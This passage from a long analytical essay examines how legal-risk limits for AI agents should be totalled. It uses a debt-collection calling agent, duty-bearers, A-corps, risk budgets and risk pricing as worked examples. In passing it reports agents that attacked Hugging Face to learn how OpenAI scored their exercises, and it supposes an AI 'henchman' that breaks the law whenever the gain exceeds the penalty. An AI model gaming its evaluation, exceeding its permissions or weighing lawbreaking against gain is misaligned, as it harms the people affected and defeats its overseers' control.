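A fleet's average violation rate can also be low while the rate for one group of people is high. A fleet with 1,000 illegal calls in 10 million has a rate of 0.01%. If all 1,000 come from the 20,000 calls to people who have recently moved, the rate for those people is 5%. When Waymo announced its recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did. Even if that is right, it does not resolve the complaint about school buses, and the company changed its software anyway.

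Finally, a rate doesn't reflect growth in the number of calls. Suppose human collectors break the law on 2 calls in 10,000, and agents on 1. If agents take over the 10 million calls a month that people used to make, violations fall from 2,000 to 1,000 a month. But agents are cheap, so agencies may start pursuing debts that were never worth a person's time. At 50 million calls a month, agents would commit 5,000 violations, more than twice as many as the human collectors did, even though their rate is still half as high.

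## Whether the unit follows the party that bears the duty

A limit on risk needs somebody who has to keep to it. That suggests a way to choose the unit without deciding between actions, copies and fleets, which is to find the party that bears the duty and add up everything that party does. Nobody seems to have argued this for AI agents, but the argument would go like this:

1. A limit on legal risk is a duty, because it requires somebody to keep a total below a certain figure.
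2. A duty covers all the conduct of whoever bears it, and nobody else's.
3. So the acts to add together are all the acts of the party that bears the duty.

The argument would close one of the loopholes in counting by deployment. The collection agency could call its northern and southern campaigns two deployments, but it would not get a second allowance, because both campaigns are the agency's conduct.

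The weak step is the inference from line 2 to line 3. Suppose a haulage firm may not load any lorry above 40 tonnes. The firm bears this duty for every lorry it runs, but nobody adds the loads together. Regulation F likewise binds the debt collector, but calls are counted per debt over seven days. If we know who bears a duty, we know whose acts can breach it, but not which of those acts to add up or over what period.

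Line 1 could also refer to either of two duties. The first is the collector's duty not to call debtors after 9 p.m. The second, which could fall on somebody else, is to keep the risk of such calls within a limit. In a passage that Lawfare reprints, O'Keefe and colleagues say that developers and principals should both have to ensure that their agents follow the law. The collector's duty covers the agency's 10,000 calls, while a developer's duty to build a law-following model would cover 10 million. Who can bear either duty depends partly on an AI agent's legal status.

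### If the AI is a tool

Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that AI agents are "fundamentally software". They use the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, for example by restricting what an AI agent can do on outside systems. They would do this rather than try to manage AI agents with the incentives and penalties that work on human agents.

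On this view, a person or company bears every duty. A Canadian tribunal took a similar line in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger bad advice. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this.

If the unit is the company's conduct, it includes what the company's human staff do. Suppose the agency's AI makes 10,000 calls a month, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of illegality, and its staff make 2,000, each with a 2 in 10,000 risk. The expected number of monthly violations is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. If the AI takes over the staff's calls, the total falls to 1.2. A limit of 1.1 on the AI deployment would forbid this change, even though the change would reduce expected violations. A limit of 1.3 on the whole agency would encourage it.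 This is a good reason to count by company when people and AI agents do the same work.

It can be unclear which company bears the duty. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that a firm selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. If such a firm has its own duty, its total covers applicants to all the employers that use its software. Blycha and colleagues write that current protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They also believe that people in most organisations now use AI agents without approval, so a company's total may include acts that its directors don't know about.

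### Employers and employees

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is usually liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. If fifty human debt collectors each make one wrongful call, their agency is liable for all fifty, which fits adding up the risk across the whole organisation.

An employer is not normally liable, however, for something an employee does entirely for their own purposes. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart could still be liable if a manager had ordered the killing, or if the company had been careless in hiring or supervising the killer. The employee is liable in any case.

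That boundary is hard to apply to a copy of a model, which does nothing outside its work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI scored their exercises. They could be described as doing the job OpenAI had given them badly, or as pursuing a project of their own. If only acts within the scope of the job count toward the employer's total, the second description would exclude the worst acts.

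Employment law also assumes that the employee has something to lose. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a human agent who has permission to spend $100 on a courier but spends $150. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent has to pay it. A software agent can't pay, so the loss falls on somebody else.

A more basic obstacle is that *respondeat superior* applies only when the employee has committed a tort, and something with no legal duties cannot commit one (O'Keefe 2025, *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*).

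### If the AI has duties of its own

O'Keefe calls this the Law-Grounding Problem. Current law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so for now an AI agent told to follow the law has no law to follow.

One way around the problem is what O'Keefe calls the Fictive Approach, in which an AI agent "breaks the law" if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. This requires no new legal category and probably matches how people already talk. He prefers the Actual Approach, in which the law would make AI agents "legal actors" that have duties but need not have rights. They would not be legal persons, though lawmakers could give them rights later.

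His main reason is that AI agents may soon do things that no human could do, such as talk to hundreds of people at once or copy themselves and predict what the copies will think. When the eight copies of the calling agent each ring the same debtor once in a week, a court using the Fictive Approach has to imagine humans in their place, but it could imagine one person making eight calls or eight people making one call each. The court needs to know which is right, and it cannot learn that from the comparison with humans. The Fictive Approach also cannot handle a law that applies only to AI agents, such as a rule that they must disclose that they are AIs to the people they call, because no human could break it.

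If an AI agent bears the duty, the duty-bearer argument makes that agent the unit, but it doesn't settle what counts as one agent. O'Keefe says that courts may need new doctrines for deciding when several instances of a model count as the same actor, and he does not propose one. So we still have to choose between instances, weights, characters and shared goals, a choice the argument was supposed to avoid.

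With people, the bearer of a duty exists before anyone writes the law, so one can work out what the duty covers from who bears it. With AI agents, lawmakers would have to decide what the bearer is. They could sensibly base that decision on how they want risk to be totaled, for example by treating all the copies at one agency as a single actor so that their risks add up. But then the choice of unit would determine the bearer, which is the reverse of what the argument requires.

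Lawfare reports two objections to the proposal itself, neither of which helps settle the unit over which risk should be added up. Some participants at the Cambridge workshop worried that giving duties to AI agents would distract attention from developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that recognising AI agents as actors makes it clearer that developers are creating a new kind of actor, and so clearer what developers owe. Others thought that duties without any rights would be unworkable, since a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require rights to counsel and appeal. Lawfare accepts this point but suggests that AI agents could still have far fewer rights than people.

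### If the AI acts through a company

Arbel and colleagues would give AI agents a company to act through, which they call an A-corp, to avoid having to decide what an AI agent is. People would own the A-corp, and AI systems would run it. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A public registry would list its owners.

It would work roughly like this:

1. The owner gives a managing AI a private key, which is a secret code that can sign the company's actions.
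2. The manager issues tokens to other AI systems, each carrying limited powers. One might let its holder inspect network settings but not change them, and another might allow purchases of up to $100.
3. When an AI system acts for the company, it presents its token. A bank or supplier checks the token against the registry and refuses anything outside its powers.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back through the chain of tokens to the master key, and from there to the company and its owners.

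Anything an AI does under the company's identity is solely the company's act. An ordinary employer can sometimes argue in its defence that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp cannot, because the law does not recognise anyone inside it who could have acted alone.

Under the duty-bearer argument, the unit would then be everything the company has signed. Copying an agent would not split the total. If one calling agent becomes seventeen, all seventeen sign with the company's credentials, so their calls are added together whether or not the agents share a goal or a memory.

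The method works less well for acts that need no signature. A bank can refuse an unsigned payment, but nobody checks for a signature when an agent guesses the default password on a neighbour's router. Arbel and colleagues say that without a valid certificate the company has not legally acted. They want the law to require AI agents to act through registered companies when they deal with the public, and to penalise false credentials and businesses that do not check credentials. That would help, but if a risk limit counted only signed acts, an agent could stay within it by leaving its illegal acts unsigned.

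Owners could also raise their total limit by registering more companies. Suppose each company is allowed 0.01 expected violations a month and each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, so one company can make 100 calls a month. An owner who wants to make 10,000 calls a month needs 100 companies, whose limits add up to one expected violation a month. If registering a company costs $500 and each call earns $5, the owner spends $50,000 on registration and earns it back in a month.

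Arbel and colleagues consider the worry that AI systems will set up a new company for every instance. They reply that registration and capital requirements create friction, and that a business split this way would be awkward to run. As an example, they note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has no risk limit that starts again with each subsidiary. The friction would depend mostly on the capital requirement. If each of 100 companies had to hold $100,000, their owner would have to tie up $10 million, which is a far stronger deterrent than the registration fee.

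Existing company law would help only in part. Owners of an A-corp would normally lose no more than their stake. Courts can make owners pay personally if the owners gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to be quick to do so. That determines who pays a company's debts, but it does not combine the risk limits of separate companies. Because the registry names the owners, a regulator could add up the risk of every company that one person owns. The unit would then be the owner, and a company with three unrelated owners would count toward three totals.

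Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to obey the law mostly because damages would take away resources that their AI managers need. Such a company need not care about legality for its own sake, so, like the AI henchman, it might break the law when the gain exceeded the expected penalty. It would therefore still need a separate limit on risk.

### Comparing an AI with everyone who does the same thing

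One proposed legal standard for AI spans all these parties. Negligence usually depends on whether somebody took reasonable care. In 2025 Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposed that an AI behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the "combined incident rate for all actors", human and AI, engaged in the same type of conduct, as quoted in Lawfare. The proposal grew out of a doubt that ordinary human behaviour is a high enough standard for machines.

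The standard concerns injuries, but one could apply the same test to violations. Suppose that in one year people make 30 million debt-collection calls and break the law on 2 in 10,000, while AI agents make 10 million and break it on 1 in 10,000. That gives 7,000 violations in 40 million calls, or 1.75 per 10,000. A small developer's model with a rate of 1.5 per 10,000 would pass. If AI agents later make 30 million of the calls and people make 10 million, at the same rates, the combined rate falls to 1.25 per 10,000, and the small developer's model would fail even though its behaviour has not changed.

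This has the attraction of raising the standard as the work gets safer. But unless all models are equally good, some will always be worse than average. If AI agents make all the calls and the average rate falls to one in a billion, a model with a rate of two in a billion would still count as unreasonable.

The test also needs a unit over which to measure the AI's rate. A single copy makes too few calls to give a reliable rate, so the unit would have to be larger, such as all copies of the model.

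Diamantis's standard is a problem for the duty-bearer argument because it compares one party's record with a total that does not belong to any single party. The developer or deployer may have to meet the standard, but whether it does depends partly on decisions by thousands of other companies and their staff.

### One late call and four parties

Under each view so far, a single party bears the duty, but several parties can owe duties that concern the same act. Suppose a small lender uses the collection agency's website to assign an account and asks for a call that evening. The agency's AI agent calls the debtor at 8.40 p.m. in the time zone of her area code. She has moved, and it is 9.40 p.m. where she lives, so the call is illegal.

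The lender gave the order and may have known her new address without passing it on. The rule on calling hours binds the agency as the debt collector. The developer trained a model that relies on area codes. If AI agents become legal actors, the agent that placed the call has also broken the law.

The call counts toward a different total depending on whose conduct is being added up. The lender has 300 calls made on its accounts each month, the agency's total includes calls by its human staff, and the AI counts as a single copy. Each AI call has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a violation, and each party has a limit of 0.1 expected violations.

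| Party | Calls in its total each month | Expected violations | Within the limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the lender) | 300 | 0.03 | Yes |
| AI (one copy) | 500 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Deployer (the agency) | 12,000 | 1.4 | No |
| Developer | 10 million | 1,000 | No |

The duty-bearer argument therefore leads to four answers about one call. Adding the four totals would not help, because each includes the late call, which would then count as four violations.

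Dividing each call's risk among its causes would count every violation once, but this works only when each violation has a single cause. Suppose half of the risk comes from the model's errors, three-tenths from the agency's settings and two-tenths from bad addresses supplied by lenders. The developer's total would fall to 500, the agency's AI calls would contribute 0.3, and the lender's total would be 0.006. The late call, however, needed two mistakes. The lender did not pass on the new address, and the agent did not look it up. Either of them could have prevented the whole violation, so there is no obvious way to split it.

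The causes may also be hidden from the people involved. Riedl and Desai point out that the company deploying an AI agent can steer it to serve the company instead of the user, for example by having a shopping agent pick an item at $450 when another seller offers it for $425. Similarly, the agency might have told its agent to prefer late calls because more people answer them. The lender's total would then include a violation caused by a policy it didn't know about.

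Legal scholars have not agreed on how to divide responsibility between these parties. Lawfare describes one proposal under which both the AI and its developer are judged, and the developer owes less care the more reasonably the AI behaved. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the deployer should be strictly liable (liable even without fault) for what its agents do. They warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using AI agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

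It may be better to accept that the parties have different duties. The agency's duty concerns calls, while the developer's concerns how it trains, tests and releases a model. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Blycha and colleagues say was filed in November 2026, takes this approach. It alleges that the company endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards. If the allegation is right, the wrong lies in OpenAI's own decisions, and the extent of that wrong does not depend on whether one or 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

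### Paying for harm and preventing it

Much of the law in this area is about who must pay after something has gone wrong, and a good rule for that picks someone who has money and could have taken precautions. A limit on risk is meant to stop some acts before they happen, so it may need a different unit. An employer can be the right party to compensate a debtor for an illegal collection call even if the best place to stop the call was a setting in the developer's model.

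The difference between bearing a legal duty and being punished for breaking it is clearest for governments. O'Keefe notes that the King of England may be immune from prosecution, but people can still discuss whether his actions are lawful. If the unit were the party that has to pay or go to prison, there might be no unit over which to add up the risk from an immune official's agents. Yet government is where O'Keefe and colleagues most want agents to refuse illegal orders. So the argument has to be about the party that bears the duty, whether or not anyone can enforce it.

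Private companies usually have to pay, but they can insure themselves. Lawfare reports the argument that liability then makes companies more careful only if insurers price the risk accurately or get customers to reduce it, and that cyber insurance does not seem to have improved security much. A company that pays the same premium whether it makes ten illegal calls or a hundred has little reason to watch its total. This supports having a limit as well as liability, but it doesn't show that both should use the same unit.

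### Totals that a copy cannot see

If the AI agent bears the duty and the agent is all the copies at the agency, then each copy has to help keep their total within the limit. But a copy that has made 300 calls may not know whether the others have made 3,000 or 9,000. It could then only guess how to keep the total within the limit, so it would be unreasonable to require it to do so.

Employers solve the same difficulty with human staff by setting rules that each person can follow alone, such as the bank clerk's limit on a single loan. The agency could tell its copies to refuse any call with a risk above one in 100,000, so that 10,000 calls would lead to at most 0.1 expected violations. The agency would bear the duty for the total, but each copy would judge one call at a time. So the party that bears a duty and the AI system that carries it out can need different units.

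The rule for each copy is only as reliable as the forecast it is based on. If the agency takes on a new client and its copies make 20,000 calls a month, every call can still pass while the expected number of violations rises to 0.2. No copy would notice the increase, so someone at the agency has to track the total across all copies.

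## Limits at several levels, and rules that need no unit

The designers don't have to use only one unit. The collection agency, for example, could have each copy refuse risky calls while a member of staff monitors the total risk. The designers could also set a separate limit at every level that matters. Or they could drop the limit and penalize the agent for each expected violation, in which case they might not need to choose a unit.

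### Three limits at once

Suppose the agency makes 10,000 calls a month, 50 to each of 200 debtors, and each call normally has a 1 in 10,000 risk of being illegal. It could set these limits:

| Level | Limit | Normal figure | What the limit would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1% risk | 0.01% | A call with a 6.9% risk because the agent has not checked the address |
| The plan for one account | 0.01 expected violations | 0.005 | A plan to call one debtor 150 times |
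| The agency's month | 2 expected violations | 1 | An increase to 25,000 calls |

A call goes ahead only if it passes all three. The limit on single calls would by itself allow up to 100 expected violations a month. The monthly limit would by itself allow a call that was certain to be illegal, provided that the total still had room for it. (Huemer's contradiction also disappears, because passing the limit on single calls no longer makes a call permissible.)

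Researchers are already building checks of this kind for harm in general. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes software that scores both the danger of an agent's next action and the danger that has built up so far, then allows, holds or blocks the action. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), the software compares each step with what remains of a budget for the whole job. If a step would exceed the budget, the agent has to find another, and if it would use the budget up exactly, the agent may take it but must then stop.

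Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated what happens without a limit on the total. Fifty purchasing agents at one company could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would tolerate $250,000 of exposure to losses it could not undo. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order was within its agent's limits, but the company's exposure exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the company's limit. When the software also checked each order against the company-wide limit, no run exceeded it.

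The total has to be checked before an agent acts. In the same simulation, a rule that stopped all the agents once actual losses reached the limit still let losses reach 2.2 times the limit when the figures arrived late. A collection agency would do worse, since it may learn of an illegal call only when a debtor complains weeks later. It would have to add up estimated risk instead, and errors in the estimates would make the total wrong. For example, if every copy of the agent misreads the consent rule and puts the risk at zero, the total never rises.

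### Dividing a total

Designers can divide a total into shares because the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the separate risks (Boole's inequality, or the union bound). If the shares add up to no more than the total and every part stays within its share, the whole stays within the total, even if the errors are related. In the table, 200 accounts with 0.01 each add up to 2, so meeting the account limits ensures that the monthly limit is met, until the agency takes on a 201st debtor.

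The bound is much too strict for a fleet whose calls all depend on one reading of the law, because it counts the doubt about that reading once for every call. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) similarly criticises an earlier control method for relying on the bound, which made its plans worse than necessary. A limit on the expected number of violations avoids this problem.

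Dividing a 1% limit for a whole fleet evenly among its 10 million calls allows each call a risk of one in a billion. An ordinary call has a risk 100,000 times higher, so the agent refuses practically every call and the 1% goes unused. The same 1% would have covered 100 ordinary calls if the fleet had refused the rest.

Designers often divide the allowed risk evenly anyway because it is easy. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor AI risk over time, divides an allowed chance of failure equally among future steps and three components of risk. It recommends an even split when there is no principled reason to favour one of them, but accepts that this may be inefficient.

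### Spending risk where it helps most

Chance-constrained planning, a method used in robotics, can divide risk unevenly. The planner looks for the best course of action that keeps the chance of failure below a fixed limit. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) gives the example of a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.01% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves more time at a corner than on a straight, so the driver should take most of the 0.01% risk at the corner.

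They also simulated two aircraft fighting a forest fire, with a limit of 0.1% on the chance of losing either one. Flying low helps a water tanker hit the fire and gives a reconnaissance aircraft sharper pictures, but flying low matters a hundred times more for the tanker. The best plan gave the tanker 99.2% of the permitted risk, and the tanker took nearly all of that risk directly above the fire.

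The aircraft reach this division by trading. A program sets a price for risk, and each aircraft calculates how much risk it would buy at that price. The program raises the price if their combined demand is above 0.1% and lowers it if demand is below 0.1%. When demand equals 0.1%, the division is the best available for the two aircraft together, even though each aircraft's calculation covers only its own flight. The proof assumes that each extra bit of risk brings less benefit than the last.

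Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, set one limit on the total risk for a team of robots that must find routes past hazards. They point out that giving each robot an equal limit can make a rescue impossible if one must enter a dangerous area while the others stay safe. Their planner can start with equal shares and then move unused risk to a robot that has no route within its own share.

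### Who may use the budget

Suppose the agency has a monthly limit of 0.1 expected violations and wants to make two types of call. It has 10,000 reminder calls, each worth $5 to the agency with a 1 in 100,000 risk of a violation, and 1,000 settlement calls, each worth $200 with a 1 in 10,000 risk. Making all of them would produce 0.2 expected violations, twice the limit. If both types come up evenly through the month, three ways of dividing the limit give very different results.

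| Rule | Calls made | Value to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each call | None | $0 |
| First come, first served | 5,000 reminders and 500 settlement calls | $125,000 |
| Most valuable use | 1,000 settlement calls | $200,000 |

With equal shares, each call is allowed a risk of about nine in a million, which even the reminders slightly exceed. First come, first served is the easiest to run, but it uses up the total halfway through the month. Similarly, when the purchasing agents had a budget equal to the company's limit, all the routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of the orders after it did.

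Giving risk to the most valuable use looks best in the table, but "valuable" there means profitable for the agency. Allocating risk by value is harmless in the firefighting case, where both aircraft serve one mission. In a fleet, the developer would have to decide whether a hospital's billing matters more than an agency's debts, or sell the risk to whoever pays most. Customers would then be buying permission to risk breaking the law, while the people they call would bear the consequences. Customers would also have a reason to exaggerate what their calls were worth, whereas Ono and Williams's aircraft report their demand accurately.

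The most valuable calls may also go mostly to one group of people. If settlement calls go mainly to debtors who recently lost their jobs, this rule puts most of the permitted risk on them.

### The last copy

Under any of these rules, the allowed risk can run out. Suppose a copy wants to make a reminder call at noon to a debtor whose address it has just checked. The risk that the call breaks the law is 1 in 100,000, but other copies have already used up the month's limit of 0.1, so it has to refuse. Another copy made an equally safe call that morning, and the calls that used up the limit may have been much riskier.

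Tarsney's objection to a lifetime risk budget seems even stronger here, since the last copy has used up none of the budget itself. But its refusal doesn't have to imply that the call is wrong. If fire regulations allow only eighty people in a shop, an assistant who turns away the eighty-first isn't accusing that customer of anything. The limit exists because of the total number of people inside, so whoever would exceed it has to be turned away.

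That defence works only if the designers solve some practical problems. Acts that the law requires, such as sending a debtor a written notice, should count toward the total but still go ahead after the limit is reached. A customer could also shut down a competitor that shares the same developer's limit by deliberately making risky calls early in the month, so the developer would need to reserve part of the limit for each customer.

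The agent might also find a safer way to do the same thing, such as sending a letter. If it can't, it could ask a person. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, someone with authority can approve an extra act, but the software charges it to a separate, audited allowance instead of raising the limit. Without that separation, staff could keep approving one more call each time the limit blocked one, until the limit no longer had any real effect.

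A daily limit on total risk prevents a sudden burst of risky actions but allows a long campaign of them, and a yearly limit does the reverse, so an agency could use both.

### A price instead of a limit

Ono and Williams's trading scheme also suggests a way to do without a counter. Once the agency knows the right price for risk, each copy can apply it independently. Let *b* be the benefit of an act, *p* its risk of illegality and *c* the price of one expected violation. Each copy acts only if *b* > *cp*.

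Suppose *c* is $1 million. A reminder call is worth $5 but costs $10 in risk, so the agent does not make it. A settlement call is worth $200 and costs $100 in risk, so the agent makes it. The copies therefore make the same 1,000 settlement calls as they would under the best division of the budget, and no copy needs to know what the others have done. Any value of *c* between $500,000 and $2 million would have the same effect here.

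The verdict also doesn't depend on how the calls are grouped. One settlement call has a net value of $200 − $100 = $100. A thousand of them have a net value of $100,000, and a million, made by a thousand agencies, have a net value of $100 million. In general, a group's net value is the sum of *bᵢ* − *cpᵢ* over its members. If every call passes by itself, every group of those calls passes too, and adding a call that fails always lowers the group's net value. The best set of calls is therefore the set that a copy would choose by judging each one alone, even if the errors are related.

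This works only for separable acts, meaning that their benefits add up, no act changes another's risk, and the agent can leave out any of them. If a debtor will pay only after a third call, the first call is useful only as part of the plan, so the agent has to judge all three together. If the agency must run a whole list of names or none of it, the benefits of the good calls can outweigh the risks of the bad ones.

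The weight *c* also has to be the same for every violation. A designer who thinks that a thousand violations are more than a thousand times as bad as one would raise the weight as the number grows, and would then have to decide whose violations to count. Even a constant weight requires deciding what counts as one violation under the law. If an agent leaves 54 accounts out of one report, *c* applies once if the violation is the faulty report, and 54 times if each omitted account is a violation.

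### What a large enough benefit can buy

A fixed price does not keep the total within a limit. If twice as many settlement calls come up next month, the agent makes them all and the expected number of violations doubles to 0.2. Tech Briefs, reporting work by Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, makes the general point that an arbitrary penalty on failure cannot explicitly bound the probability of failure. The agency could keep adjusting the price to hold the total at 0.1, but it would then need a counter again and have to choose whose calls to count.

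Across a thousand agencies, the million settlement calls would lead to about 100 violations, and the price rule permits every call. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, raises this worry about people who hold that no number of small benefits outweighs a life. They still think it is fine to drive to a shop for popcorn, but if enough people do that for long enough, somebody will certainly die so that others can have popcorn. He asks whether allowing for risk then means giving up the principle in the long run. A supporter of the price rule can say yes, because on this view the benefits were worth it.

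The rule's implication for a single act is harder to accept. If the agent may make a call with benefit *b* and risk *p*, then *c*, the price put on a violation, must be below *b*/*p*. The agent may therefore also do something that is sure to break the law for any benefit above *b*/*p*. If it may make a settlement call worth $200 at a risk of 1 in 10,000, it may also knowingly commit a crime worth $2 million. Unlike the AI henchman, the agent would count a violation that nobody could ever detect, but both would break the law for a large enough benefit. Barrington sees this as the central difficulty for absolutists who try to weigh risks. If some benefit outweighs a small risk of violating a duty, a larger benefit should apparently outweigh a larger risk.

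Giving a violation more weight does not help. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, imagines a duty that nobody should break even to save a million lives. If breaking it is at least as bad as losing a million lives, then a 1% chance of breaking it is at least as bad as losing ten thousand. Someone who thinks an act has a 1% chance of breaking this duty, because they have heard that a few morally sensitive people object to it, could not do it even to save ten thousand lives. Similarly, if an agent must not break the law for any gain below $1 billion, a settlement call with a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking it counts as a $100,000 loss, and the agent will never make one.

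### The lift operator's dog

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to multiplying wrongs by probabilities. He argues that this makes sense for someone trying to bring about as much of some value as possible, but that many theories of duty do not work that way. If lying is wrong because it shows disrespect, it does not follow that a 10% chance of lying shows a tenth as much disrespect. In his view, a change in risk can change the kind of act someone performs. Killing a person, endangering them and exposing them to a trivial risk fall under different rules, though the boundaries between them are vague.

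He admits to being a below-average driver and a terrible shot. A passenger might be more likely to die while he drives them somewhere than if he fired a few shots at them from ten metres away. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering someone. If only the probability of death and how bad a death is mattered, the shooting would be the better option, provided he gained as much from it.

Another of Tenenbaum's examples challenges the claim that grouping makes no difference. A man sometimes brings his dog to work, though he knows that one of his colleagues, he doesn't know which, is dangerously allergic to dogs. The dog could harm this person only if they were stuck in a lift together for a long time. The chance of that on one trip is tiny, so Tenenbaum thinks it is permissible for the man to bring the dog. Then the company makes him its lift operator. Each trip is as safe as before, but he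 now makes trips all day, and there is a significant chance that the dog will eventually harm his colleague. Tenenbaum thinks each trip is still permissible but bringing the dog every day is not.

No rule that gives every unit of risk the same weight can produce that pair of verdicts. Under such a rule, if the pleasure of having the dog along is worth the risk on one trip, it is worth the risk on ten thousand. A defender of the rule could reply that the man also gets ten thousand times the pleasure. Tenenbaum answers by comparing the excuses available after an accident. If it happened on an occasional visit, the man could honestly call it a tragic coincidence. The lift operator could not, because he should have known that an accident was likely sooner or later. An agency that relies on area codes for every call is in the lift operator's position, whatever each call is worth.

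This is a strong reason to judge policies as well as single calls, but an agent following it still would not know when to stop. Tenenbaum allows the man a few exceptions but does not say how many. He also accepts that some series of acts, but not all, are a different kind of act from their parts, as running a justice system differs from holding a trial. Someone would have to decide whether a month of debt-collection calls is such a series, which is again the problem of choosing a unit.

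Tenenbaum's alternative to calculating risk is to find out the answer. A host who must not serve meat to vegetarians has to ask a guest whether she is one rather than guess from where she grew up. This works better for doubts about facts, since the agent can look up where a debtor lives, than for doubts about law. Tenenbaum says that if the host has no acceptable way to find out, the duty no longer applies or gives way to another. Applied to the consent rule, that would free the agent from the law where the law is unclear.

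### A mixed rule for the calling agent

Perhaps a designer could use a risk threshold for serious crimes and a fixed penalty for minor ones. This would fit O'Keefe and colleagues' greater concern with serious crimes. For example, the agent might have to refuse any call with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being extortion, whatever the benefit, and count $500 against a call for each expected breach of the rule on calling hours.

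| Proposed call | Risk | Worth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 8.40 p.m., address not checked | 4% late | $40 | Allowed, at a price of $20 |
| At 8.40 p.m., address checked | 0.1% late | $40 | Allowed, at a price of $0.50 |
| At 9.40 p.m., and the agent knows it | Certainly late | $600 | Allowed, at a price of $500 |
| Threatens to reveal the debtor's affair unless she pays | 90% extortion | $100,000 | Refused |
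| Ordinary daytime call that might go wrong | 1 in a million extortion | $40 | Allowed |

The first two calls show one way a price works better than a threshold. With a 5% threshold, the agent could make the unchecked call and would have no reason to look up the address. With a price, looking up the address saves $19.50, so the agent should do it if the lookup costs less than that and the call could just as well wait until morning. The price also removes most of the reward for splitting an act. If the agency breaks a transfer of 100 files into twenty messages, each message carries less risk, but the total price is the same.

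The mixed rule is weakest on the third call. A law-following agent should not knowingly ring someone at 9.40 p.m. merely because $600 is more than $500. The designers could add a looser threshold for minor violations, such as 10%, so that the price applies only to acts that are probably legal. That would be sensible, but the rule would then be another set of limits, with a price for any act that stays within them. Tarsney observes that a rule that responds to both the probability and the seriousness of a violation is already close to ordinary weighing of expected costs. Without its thresholds, the mixed rule would become that kind of weighing.

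The last call has a one-in-a-million risk of extortion, so if the fleet makes 10 million such calls a month, the expected number of extortions is ten. The agent never refuses, because each call's risk is a thousandth of the threshold. The designers could limit the fleet to 0.01 expected extortions, but splitting that evenly would again leave each call a limit of one in a billion. They could instead charge $1 million for each expected extortion, but that would add only $1 to the price of a call and stop almost none of the calls. Somebody still has to decide how many of the most serious crimes are tolerable, and whose calls to count together.
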